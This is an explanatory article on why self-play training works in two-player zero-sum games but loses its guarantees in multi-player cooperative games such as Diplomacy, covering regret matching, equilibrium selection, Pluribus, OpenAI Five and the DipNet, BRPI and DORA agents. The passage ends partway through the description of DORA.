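# How AI agents learn to cooperate and negotiate with people in multi-player games

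## What kind of game requires cooperation between rivals?

Researchers have long used games to test AI programs, and most of the famous results come from games between two opponents, such as backgammon, chess, Go and two-player poker, where programs have beaten the best human players. In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to help the other. A smaller line of research studies games for three or more players, who compete for the same prize but can't get far without help from their competitors. This research mainly uses Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Players spend much of their time negotiating joint attacks in private, and they sometimes break their agreements. To do well against people, a program has to predict what they will do and behave in ways that make them willing to work with it.

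### Basic terms

A *player* is a person or program that makes decisions in a game. Researchers usually call the program an *agent*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It uses probabilities because a predictable player is easy to beat in some games. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, for example, loses to anyone who notices. The *reward* is the number a player tries to maximize. In board games it often arrives only at the end, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so moves in the middle of the game are hard to judge. Many agents therefore use a *value function*, a learned estimate of each player's expected final score from a given position. This lets an agent look one turn ahead and compare the positions it might reach without playing each of them out.

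An agent can learn its policy from people or from its own games. *Behavioural cloning* trains a model to predict what humans did in recorded games, and the agent then plays the predicted moves. *Self-play* trains an agent in games against copies of itself, so that its policy shifts towards whatever scored well. Self-play can start from random moves, without any human games, and has a mathematical guarantee for two players in pure conflict.

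A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given set of policies of the other players. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always picks rock is to always pick paper. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, caution that a best response can do arbitrarily badly against any other policies. Always picking paper, for example, loses every round to a player who always picks scissors. An *equilibrium*, usually a Nash equilibrium as here, is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing each option a third of the time.

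### Conflict, teamwork and mixed motives

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. Games of pure conflict are at one end of the range. In these games, one player's payoff rises whenever the other's falls. Chess is an example, and it is also a *two-player zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' results always add up to zero. Cooperation is impossible in such a game because no outcome is better for both players than another.

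Games of pure common interest are at the opposite end, since anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. One example is the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. Two to five players build five coloured stacks of cards, each running from 1 to 5, and share a score of one point per card, up to 25. The game is difficult because players see everyone's cards except their own. To give a partner a hint, a player uses one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour, or of one number, in that partner's hand. The team can recover tokens, but never enough to describe every card it needs.

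Good teams therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out one red card, you can infer that it is playable now, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. This is a *convention*, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the other players use it too. Hanabi also has equilibria that nobody would want. Suppose no one tries to convey anything through hints and everyone ignores the hints they get. The team scores badly, but no player can improve the score by changing alone, because the others would ignore any useful hints and give none worth listening to.

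Mixed-motive games cover the broad range between fully shared interests and pure conflict. Two people haggling over a used car both prefer a sale to no sale, but they disagree about the price. Most situations with more than two parties are also mixed-motive. Suppose that among three players every pair were in pure conflict. Whenever the first player gained, the second and third would both lose, so they would share an interest in stopping the first, which contradicts the assumption. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* allows for an exception when a game consists of separate duels and no player can intervene in anyone else's duel.

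Pure conflict is rare even in two-player games. In a standard catalogue of 144 simple games, with two players and two options each, the great majority contain some common interest. Machine learning research has nonetheless leaned towards conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* reports that roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) papers were to work on conflict games, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. The count is rough because it sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "coalitional", but the gap is wide.

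### The rules of Diplomacy

The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War. It has 75 provinces, 34 of which are *supply centres*, which count towards victory. Each player controls one of seven Great Powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The game therefore starts with 22 units on the board and 12 unowned centres. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins.

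Units are armies and fleets. Each centre supports one unit, so players who capture centres can build more units and use them to capture more. A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. After the fall turn, players gain the centres their units occupy, then build or remove units to match their number of centres. A player can leave a captured centre empty and keep it, as long as no one else occupies it at the end of a later fall turn.

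Every turn starts with negotiation, 30 minutes before the opening turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players then write orders for all their units in secret and reveal them at the same moment. Apart from the draw that assigns the countries, chance plays no part. A unit can receive one of four orders:

- *Hold*: the unit stays and defends its province.
- *Move*: the unit goes to an adjacent province. If another unit is there, this is an attack.
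- *Support*: the unit stays put and lends its strength to another unit's move or defence.
- *Convoy*: a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another.

In Diplomacy, a unit has about 26 valid orders on average, and these multiply across units and players. Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves for a chess player.

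The support order makes players need each other. All units are equally strong, and each province can hold only one. A lone attacker therefore cannot push out a lone defender, and two lone units that try to enter the same empty province both stay where they were. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the opposition, and only supporting units can add strength. An enemy can cancel that support by attacking the supporting unit from a third province, even if the enemy's attack fails.

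Anthony and colleagues illustrate this with a fight over Burgundy. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, so neither army gets in. France can break the tie by having its army in Marseilles support the move, which makes it two against one. Germany can't stop this alone. It needs Italy to attack Marseilles from Piedmont, which cuts the French support and restores the tie.

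In Diplomacy, players can use support and convoy orders to help another player's units, and they don't need permission to give support. A rulebook diagram shows an English army travelling from London to Tunis in a single turn because a French fleet in the western Mediterranean completes the chain of English ships. Each player starts with three or four units against 18 or 19 belonging to others, so a player without allies is heavily outnumbered. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe cooperation as almost essential to victory, even though only one player can win.

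### One attack, three outcomes

Suppose it is a fall turn in Diplomacy with only four units in play. Turkey has an army in Bulgaria and Russia has a fleet in Rumania, and each owns the province it occupies. Austria has an army in Serbia, which borders both provinces, and a fleet in Greece, which borders Bulgaria. Turkey asks Austria to support an attack on Rumania, and Austria agrees. Turkey then orders its army from Bulgaria to Rumania, while Russia orders its fleet to hold. The result depends on the orders Austria wrote.

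| Austria's orders | Strength in Rumania | Result | Change in centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serbia supports the Turkish attack | 2 against 1 | Turkey takes Rumania | Turkey +1, Russia −1 |
| Both units hold | 1 against 1 | Nothing moves | None |
| Serbia attacks Bulgaria, with support from Greece | 1 against 1 | The Turkish army is stuck in Bulgaria and Austria drives it out | Austria +1, Turkey −1 |

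On this turn alone, Austria does best by breaking its word. If it keeps its promise, Turkey gets a centre, while Austria gets only a weaker Russia and some claim on Turkish help later. Whether that claim is worth more than Bulgaria depends on later turns. Every player sees the revealed orders, so a betrayal also affects how the other five players deal with Austria from then on.

The rulebook's sample game contains a more complex version of the same attack. In the fall of 1902, Turkey moves on Rumania with support from its fleet in the Black Sea, giving the attack a strength of two. Russian units in Sevastopol and Galicia support the defence. A Turkish attack on Sevastopol cuts one of those supports, which leaves two against two, a standoff. Austria's army in Vienna then cuts the other support by attacking Galicia, while its army in Serbia supports the Turkish move. Either Austrian move would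 have been enough for Turkey to succeed, but without Austria's help the attack would have failed.

### Promises as cheap talk

In *full-press* Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and in private, while in *no-press* Diplomacy they send no messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) also lists a public-press version, where everyone sees every message. The rules for moving units are the same in every version. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* that negotiation affects the course of a game only if it leads someone to choose different orders.

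In the no-press game, where players can't exchange messages, they still cooperate by signaling with their orders. Unrequested support suggests an alliance, and massing units on a border amounts to a declaration of war. Some online games accept orders that can't be carried out, and players use those as signals too. Paquette and colleagues give the example of Russia issuing an impossible order to support an army's move from Paris to London, to hint that France should attack England.

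In the full-press game, players may say anything they like, put agreements in writing, and then ignore them. Game theorists call this *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Wolitzky (2024) explains in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, that such messages carry no information in equilibrium in a zero-sum game. A chess player, for example, does better to ignore anything the opponent would like them to believe. Messages can carry information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly coincide. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two views common among economists, that talk generally leads people to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible.

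In Diplomacy, even honest allies need to talk, because a support order has to name the exact move it supports. If Austria supports a Turkish attack from Bulgaria on Rumania but Turkey sends the army elsewhere, the support is wasted. Two players who both want Russia out of Rumania therefore have good reason to tell each other the truth about this turn's orders, but each still has to judge whether the other really wants that. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold, and two German units that were counting on the space could not move. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) contrasts Diplomacy with chess, Go and poker, where communication has no value, and presents Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in ordinary English.

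### Scoring a game that nobody wins

Many games of Diplomacy end without a winner. Once one player pulls ahead, the others often combine to hold that player below 18 centres and then agree on a draw. About 60% of the human games in the statistics that Paquette and colleagues compiled ended that way. Researchers who want to compare agents therefore need a way to divide credit, and a common one is the *sum-of-squares score*. If C_i is the number of centres that player i owns at the end, then

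score of player i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²).

A player who wins outright scores the whole point. If a game instead stops with the centres split 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the squares of those numbers are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. The leader scores 100/238, or 42%, with only 29% of the centres, because squaring gives larger holdings a more than proportional share.

The seven scores always add up to 1, so seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or about 14.3%, over many games. This is the baseline for judging any agent. Some researchers call Diplomacy a seven-player zero-sum game because the total is fixed, and subtracting 1/7 from every score makes the scores add up to zero. The label can mislead, because any two of the seven players may still gain together at the expense of the rest, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game whatever helps one player hurts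 the other. In the table below, for example, England and Germany each take one centre from France, the leader.

| Power | Centres before | Score before | Centres after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 10 | 42.0% | 8 | 28.3% |
| Turkey | 8 | 26.9% | 8 | 28.3% |
| England | 6 | 15.1% | 7 | 21.7% |
| Germany | 5 | 10.5% | 6 | 15.9% |
| Russia | 3 | 3.8% | 3 | 4.0% |
| Italy | 2 | 1.7% | 2 | 1.8% |
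| Austria | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The other players' gains all come from France's score. England and Germany gain the most, but Turkey, Russia and Italy also score a little more without doing anything, because a smaller France reduces the sum that everyone's square is divided by.

These incentives depend on the scoring system. Under draw-size scoring, the other common method, all survivors of a draw share the point equally. The six surviving powers in the table would each get about 16.7% before and after the attack. England and Germany would have no reason to take those two centres unless France was close to 18 or they hoped to win outright.

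## Why does self-play work for two opponents and lose its guarantee with more players?

Diplomacy scores always add up to 1, just as chess results always add up to zero, yet self-play has a guarantee only in chess. The guarantee rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928 and which covers finite two-player zero-sum games. By this theorem, every such game has a *value*, V. The first player has a policy that averages at least V against every opponent, and the second player has a policy that holds every opponent to at most V. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write it as

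max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V

where x and y are the two players' policies and A is the table of the first player's payoffs. On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Since the two sides are equal, a player with the right policy loses nothing by announcing it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, you can tell your opponent that you will pick each option a third of the time, and they still can't beat you on average.

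In a balanced game V is zero, so an agent with an equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average to anyone, even an opponent who has studied it for years. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) counts a game as balanced if the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side. The agent needs no model of its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors it doesn't win on average either, but in a complicated game like poker, people make mistakes that lose them money against the agent.

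It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the agent learns. Suppose one training run produces the equilibrium policies X and Y, and another produces X′ and Y′. X averages at least V against any opponent, and Y′ holds any opponent to an average of at most V. So when X plays Y′, X averages exactly V, and neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. X and Y′ therefore form an equilibrium, even though they never trained together.

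### How self-play finds an equilibrium

One common method is *regret matching*, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used to choose orders in Diplomacy. An action's *regret*, R, is how much more the player would have scored so far by always choosing that action, if everyone else had played the same way. All regrets start at zero, and each round has three steps:

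1. Each player gives every action a probability in proportion to its positive regret: π(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ_b max(0, R(b)). If no action has positive regret, all actions get the same probability.
2. Each player draws an action from its policy.
3. Each player works out v(a), the score that each action a would have earned against what the others just did. It then updates the regrets: R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − Σ_b π(b)v(b). The last term is the average score of the policy it used.

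Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with equal probabilities and the opponent plays scissors. Rock would have scored 1, paper −1 and scissors 0. The policy's average score was 0, so these scores are also the regrets. Only rock has positive regret, so the player picks rock for certain in round two. If the opponent then plays paper, the regrets from both rounds add up to 1 for rock, 0 for paper and 2 for scissors. In round three the player picks rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

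*Hedge* works from each action's average score so far, Q(a), and gives every action some probability:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/κ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/κ)

The *temperature* κ controls how strongly the policy favours the action with the best average score so far. At a high temperature all actions are about equally likely, and near zero the player almost always picks the best-scoring one. A standard choice is κ = 1/√t after t rounds, so the policy favours that action more strongly as evidence builds up. In the example above, the averages after two rounds are 0 for rock, −0.5 for paper and 0.5 for scissors. Hedge then picks rock 28% of the time, paper 14% and scissors 58%.

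Both methods are *no-regret* algorithms, meaning a player's regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the others do. The policies may keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors, but each player's average policy over all rounds is what matters.

With two opponents in a zero-sum game, low regret leads to equilibrium. Let r₁ be the most that player 1 could have gained per round, on average, by playing one fixed policy throughout, and let r₂ be the same for player 2. Then no fixed policy can earn player 1 more than its actual average score plus r₁ against player 2's average policy, and the same limit holds for player 2 with r₂. The two actual average scores add up to zero, so the players' possible gains from abandoning their average policies total at most r₁ + r₂. As the regrets shrink toward zero, the average policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

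### What more players get instead

That cancellation generally fails with three or more players, and it also fails with two players who share some interests. No-regret learning then leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) defines this as a distribution over everyone's joint play in which no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

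Such an equilibrium describes the players' joint behavior, which MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, compare to play under a mediator, such as a traffic light. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, where a driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and both get −10 if they both go and crash. A light that lets each driver through half the time gives each an average of 0.5. If the other driver follows the light, always going would average −4.5 and always stopping would give 0, so neither driver can gain by committing to one action.

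Without the light, if each driver still goes half the time, independently of the other, they crash in a quarter of their meetings and average −2.25 each. Either would do better by always stopping, so their separate policies are no longer in equilibrium. In self-play, the copies adjust to each other round by round, so their shared training history can coordinate them as the light did. An agent that then plays with strangers brings only its own policy, without the partners that policy was adjusted to.

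In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, Bakhtin and colleagues report that the hedge algorithm still often comes close to a Nash equilibrium in practice. But no known algorithm does so quickly in every game. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) describes a proof by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein that no method of adapting to past rounds converges efficiently to even an approximate Nash equilibrium in all games. Calculating an equilibrium directly is also hard, even for two players who know the whole payoff table. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) presents a fast algorithm for such games, but its answer may still leave a player able to gain about 0.31 by switching strategies, where payoffs run from 0 to 1. The earlier barrier was 1/3.

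A perfect equilibrium solver would still not restore the guarantee, as a very small game is enough to show.

### Three players, one alliance

Players A, B and C each point at one of the other two at the same time. If two players point at each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 1/3.

| Players who point at each other | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
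| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B and C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The payoffs always add up to 1, as in Diplomacy. Suppose A and B point at each other. A can't gain by switching to C, because it would get 1/2 if C is pointing at A and 1/3 otherwise. The same goes for B. C gets 0 whichever way it points. Nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so are the other two pairings.

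An agent that learned to play as A in the A–B pairing averages 1/2 in training. If it then meets a B and a C that point at each other, it scores 0 whatever policy it follows, because their choices alone determine the result. A can therefore guarantee itself only 0 in this game, whereas a player in a two-player zero-sum game can guarantee itself the equilibrium value.

Combining policies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium either. If A comes from a run that settled on A–B, B from one that settled on B–C, and C from one that settled on A–C, then A points at B, B points at C and C points at A, so everyone gets 1/3. This isn't an equilibrium, because any one of them could get 1/2 by pointing back at the player pointing at it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the same problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, where players choose spots on a ring and want to be far from one another.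 Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each pick a different even spacing will probably end up unevenly spread.

MacQueen and Wright show that the guarantee can fail even when a game consists of separate two-player contests, with no alliances to form. In their game Offense-Defense, one player chooses whether to defend or relax, and each of the other two attacks either that player or the other attacker. Someone who attacks a relaxed player wins a point from them. An attacker can also win a point from the other attacker by attacking them while they attack the first player. It is an equilibrium for the first player to relax while the two attackers fight each other, since an attacker who switched to the relaxed player would lose as much as it won. But if both attack the relaxed player, that player loses two points. Defending would have lost no points, but training gave the agent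 no reason to prefer it.

### North or south

Self-play can go wrong even when players have no conflict of interest. Suppose two allies have to meet but can't talk, and each goes north or south. They score 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 if they don't. Human players go north 90% of the time out of habit.

When two copies of an agent learn this game by regret matching, they start by choosing at random. If both go south in the first round, the regret for south rises to 0.5 and the regret for north falls to −0.5, so both copies go south from then on. If both go north first, they stay north. Either way, they score 1 in every later round, and each policy is a best response to the other.

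| Agent's policy | Score with its own copy | Score with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always north | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always south | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| North 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The first two agents both score perfectly in training, so you can't tell from their scores which one you have. The last agent copies people exactly but does worse with them than the agent that always goes north, because it sometimes goes south when they go north. It still scores far better with people than the south agent does, despite its lower score in self-play.

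Game theorists call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*. The game has several equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players reach. People often follow custom, while self-play can settle on an equilibrium through luck in the first few rounds. On one binary choice, a run has an even chance of matching human custom. If an alliance depended on ten such independent choices, only about one run in a thousand would match people on all of them.

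Real games have many more than ten ways to coordinate. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case. Agents that learn from scratch to message each other might develop a code that works well, but it would almost certainly not be English. The same problem can arise without messages. The 2021 Diplomacy work found signs of it when an agent trained without human games joined players whose habits came from people.

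### When learners don't cooperate at all

The south-going agent is willing to cooperate but has the wrong convention. Learners can also fail to cooperate when there is only one sensible way to do it. Hughes and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-player game called Matching. Each player picks red or blue. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. If all three choose the same colour, each gets 1/3.

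Suppose the third player always picks red. The other two could shut it out by both picking blue, which would raise their scores from 1/3 to 1/2. But consider one of them while its partner is still learning and picks blue with probability q:

- Blue earns q/2, because it pays only if the partner also picks blue.
- Red earns q/2 + (1 − q)/3, because it pays whichever colour the partner picks.

Red is better unless the partner is certain to pick blue. Each learner therefore shifts towards red, which lowers q for the other and makes blue even less attractive. Hughes and colleagues found that the pair ended up choosing red from every starting point except the alliance.

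The learners do worse in a second game, Odd One Out, where a player whose choice differs from the other two takes the whole point. Suppose again that the third player always picks red. If a learner's partner also picks red, the learner gets 1 with blue and only 1/3 with red. If the partner picks blue, the learner gets nothing with either colour. Blue is therefore sometimes better and never worse, so both learners settle on it. The red player is then the odd one out and takes the point, leaving the learners with nothing. If each learner had picked red three quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8 each.

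Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions each, symmetric between the players. In 54% of them, one player could follow a fixed policy that left the other two in a dilemma, where they would gain by cooperating but each had a reason not to. That percentage doesn't carry over to Diplomacy, which is a far larger game, but its players face a similar incentive. Supporting another player uses up a unit's turn, and it benefits the player who gives the support only if the other is likely to return the favour. In self-play, copies of an agent that haven't yet learned to return favours give each other little reason to start.

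The remedies are different too. An agent with the wrong convention needs to know what its partners do, but that knowledge wouldn't help two learners stuck on red, because red is the right reply to what the other currently does. Hughes and colleagues got agents to form alliances by letting them sign binding contracts, which Diplomacy doesn't have. Other researchers have changed the learning rule so that an agent accounts for how it affects what others learn.

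### Why more computing power doesn't help

More computing power allows more rounds of self-play, which bring the players closer to an equilibrium. With hedge, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Soleymani and Piliouras's faster algorithm shrinks the error in proportion to 1/T when every player uses it, so the same improvement takes only ten times as many. In games with more than two players, both methods are still guaranteed to approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

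The agent that always goes south already gets the highest possible score in self-play and has no regret. More training would not change its policy, because neither the payoffs nor its copies' behaviour reflects human custom. A larger computer could list both equilibria but would still have no basis for choosing north. In Matching, extra training moves the policies in the wrong direction, since every update brings the learners closer to red.

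Bakhtin and colleagues therefore write that self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people in games that involve cooperation, even with infinite computing power and memory. Without that guarantee, a particular run might still go north, and in some games the problem can hardly arise.

### Six-player poker

Poker seems to be a counterexample. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em and learned its basic strategy through self-play, without any human games. It used a form of *counterfactual regret minimization*, which tracks regrets at each decision point, as regret matching does for a single decision. This method isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with six players. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the time. During play, Pluribus refined the strategy by searching a few moves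 ahead.

In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such players. The standard error was 2.5, even after a correction for luck, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

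Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that poker players have limited opportunity to communicate and collude, and that existing self-play methods fail in some very simple coordination games. A poker player doesn't need a partner to win a hand, so an agent doesn't lose allies by playing unusually.

MacQueen and Wright make this explanation more exact by proving that self-play is safe in a multiplayer game that is close to a set of two-player zero-sum duels, provided that each pair's policies are also close to an equilibrium of their duel. Let δ be the largest gap between a player's real payoffs and the sum of their payoffs in the duels, and γ the most that any player could gain by switching policy in a single duel. With n players, an agent scores at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ less against strangers than it did in training. Offense-Defense has a δ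 of zero, but its γ is large, which is why the relaxed player can lose so much.

The test used a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. Within the range of policies that self-play produced, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which puts the possible loss against agents from other runs at about 0.026. Both values were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, where partners depend on conventions. Texas hold'em is too large to check this way, so the explanation for Pluribus remains a conjecture, though the contrast between the two small games supports it.

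### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. It looks like a ten-player game that requires a lot of cooperation. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned the game through self-play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, on a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes.

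In these matches, the teammates were copies of one policy. They shared a goal and had almost the same view of the game at every moment. They also followed any conventions they had developed in training, so no teammate could misread them. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, which made the contest zero-sum. In game theory terms, it was a match between two players who each controlled five heroes.

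Even with two players, the guarantee holds only for an equilibrium policy, and a self-play run may not reach one. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions, a method that has not been proven to reach an equilibrium. Twenty-nine public teams beat it a total of 42 times. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat Dota 2 agents as they gained experience against them, and suggest this may be because the agents were not playing an equilibrium.

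OpenAI Five also played on mixed teams, where people controlled some of the heroes. The members of a mixed team don't all share one policy, so the team no longer acts as a single player. OpenAI had expected to need special training for this and was surprised by how well the agent did without any. Testers said they felt supported by their computer teammates, and one recalled an agent sacrificing its hero for hers. OpenAI described the ability as rudimentary. Its evidence came from testers' impressions and included no measurement of how mixed teams performed against all-human or all-computer ones. Cooperation is also easier for a newcomer in Dota 2 than in Diplomacy, because the rules fix the teams before the game begins.

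## What happened when self-play agents entered seven-player Diplomacy?

Diplomacy players form and break alliances during the game, so an agent's habits affect who can work with it. Between 2019 and 2021, three research teams tried self-play on the no-press version. Teams led from Mila in Montreal and from DeepMind first trained their agents on human games, and a team at Facebook later trained one from scratch.

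All three teams tested agents by playing one copy of an agent against six copies of another, then swapping the roles. A lone agent as good as the other six would average one seventh, or 14.3%. The opponents in these tests were programs, so agents that imitate people had to substitute for human players.

### DipNet

Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, a neural network that learned to predict human orders from 156,468 games. About two thirds of these were full-press games with the messages left out. DipNet reads the position and the previous turn's orders, then chooses orders for one unit at a time, so that later orders can fit earlier ones. On games it hadn't seen, it matched a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. It beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules. When one DipNet played against six copies of Albert, the strongest of these programs, it won 28.9%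 of its games. One Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8%.

The team then trained DipNet further by self-play for about a million steps, with copies of it controlling all seven powers. The reward was the average of two scores. The first gave an agent a point for each centre it gained and deducted one for each it lost. The second, given at the end of the game, awarded 34 points to a winner or, in a draw, split them among the survivors in proportion to their centres.

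Self-play changed DipNet's overall strength very little. In a tournament with randomly mixed tables, the self-play version was rated 27.4 and the pure imitator 28.1, which is not a significant difference. When Anthony and colleagues later tested the two versions against each other, the self-play agent scored 15.1% among six imitators, about what an imitator would have scored in its place. But an imitator scored only 8.3% among six self-play agents. A reviewer of the paper by Paquette and colleagues had warned in 2019 that agents trained by self-play often learn to collude implicitly with their own copies, which puts a lone outsider at a tremendous disadvantage.

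Paquette and colleagues also measured how the agents helped each other. They called a support order *cross-support* if it supported another player's unit, and counted it as *effective* if the attack or defence would have failed without it.

| Games between | Cross-support as a share of all support orders | Effective share of cross-support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
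| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Imitation-only DipNets | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Self-play DipNets | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the agents supported each other more often, but a smaller share of that support made a difference. Multiplying the two columns gives the number of effective cross-supports per 1,000 support orders, which fell from 7.5 to 4.8. The figure was about 11 for people playing without messages and 34 for people who could talk. The measure is a little unfair to people playing without messages, because they sometimes support a move that would succeed anyway to signal friendship. Even so, Paquette and colleagues concluded that the coordination DipNet had learned from people seemed to deteriorate in self-play.

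### Best response policy iteration

Anthony and colleagues made self-play work much better by adapting *fictitious play*, a procedure from the 1950s in which each player repeatedly switches to a best response to the average of the others' play so far. The averaging helps keep players from cycling through responses to each other's latest policies. With more than two players, a continuous-time version of fictitious play leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, as no-regret methods do.

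An exact best response is out of reach in Diplomacy, so the team approximated it one turn at a time:

1. Draw a few candidate sets of orders for the player from a *candidate policy*.
2. Draw B sets of orders for the other six players from the policies they are assumed to follow.
3. Score each candidate c by the average value of the positions it would lead to: Q(c) = (1/B) Σ_k V(T(s, c, b_k)). Here s is the current position, b_k is the k-th set of opponents' orders, T gives the next position and V is the value function.
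4. Play the candidate with the highest score.

The agents play many games this way. New networks then learn to predict the chosen orders and the final results, and the cycle repeats. Anthony and colleagues call this family of methods *best response policy iteration*. FPPI-2, the variant that did best head-to-head, takes the opponents' orders from a randomly chosen earlier version of the agent.

Two features limit how far the agent drifts from human play. Training starts from a network that imitates people, and that network keeps supplying half of the candidates throughout. An agent can't abandon human-like moves completely if they are always on the list and sometimes score best. The team tested several candidate policies, with these average scores:

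| Source of candidate orders | Alone among six DipNets | Alone among six agents from this project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human imitator only | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Half human imitator, half latest policy | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Latest policy only | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Agents that drew candidate moves only from their own latest policy were competitive with other self-play agents. Training had made them stronger players, since a lone DipNet scored only 1.6% against six of them. But when one of these agents played against six DipNets, which imitate people, it did no better than another DipNet would have done. Agents that also considered human candidate moves kept an advantage when playing among DipNets.

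FPPI-2, which used the half-and-half mixture, scored 19.4% alone against six DipNets, while a lone DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of FPPI-2. The new agents supported other players' moves more often than the imitators did, supported other players' defences less often, and attacked their neighbours more. They remained easy to exploit. The best program that Anthony and colleagues designed to exploit them won 48% of the time against six copies of its target.

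### How DORA learns without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues removed human data altogether in 2021. Their agent, DORA, starts with two untrained networks. A policy network proposes orders and a value network estimates each player's final score. At every turn of a self-play game, DORA goes through the following loop:

1. *Propose.* The policy network draws 250 sets of orders for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 that the network considers most likely.
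2. *Solve.* DORA treats the turn as a complete game in which each player picks one of its 50 candidates and the value network scores the resulting position. It runs 256 rounds of regret matching to approximate an equilibrium of this small game.
3. *Add new actions.* DORA looks for good orders missing from the list. It takes one of a player's best candidates, picks a random spot on the map and gives new orders to that player's units around it. After making about 1,000 such variations, it adds the best one if it would raise the player's expected score by more than 0.04. It then solves the turn again.
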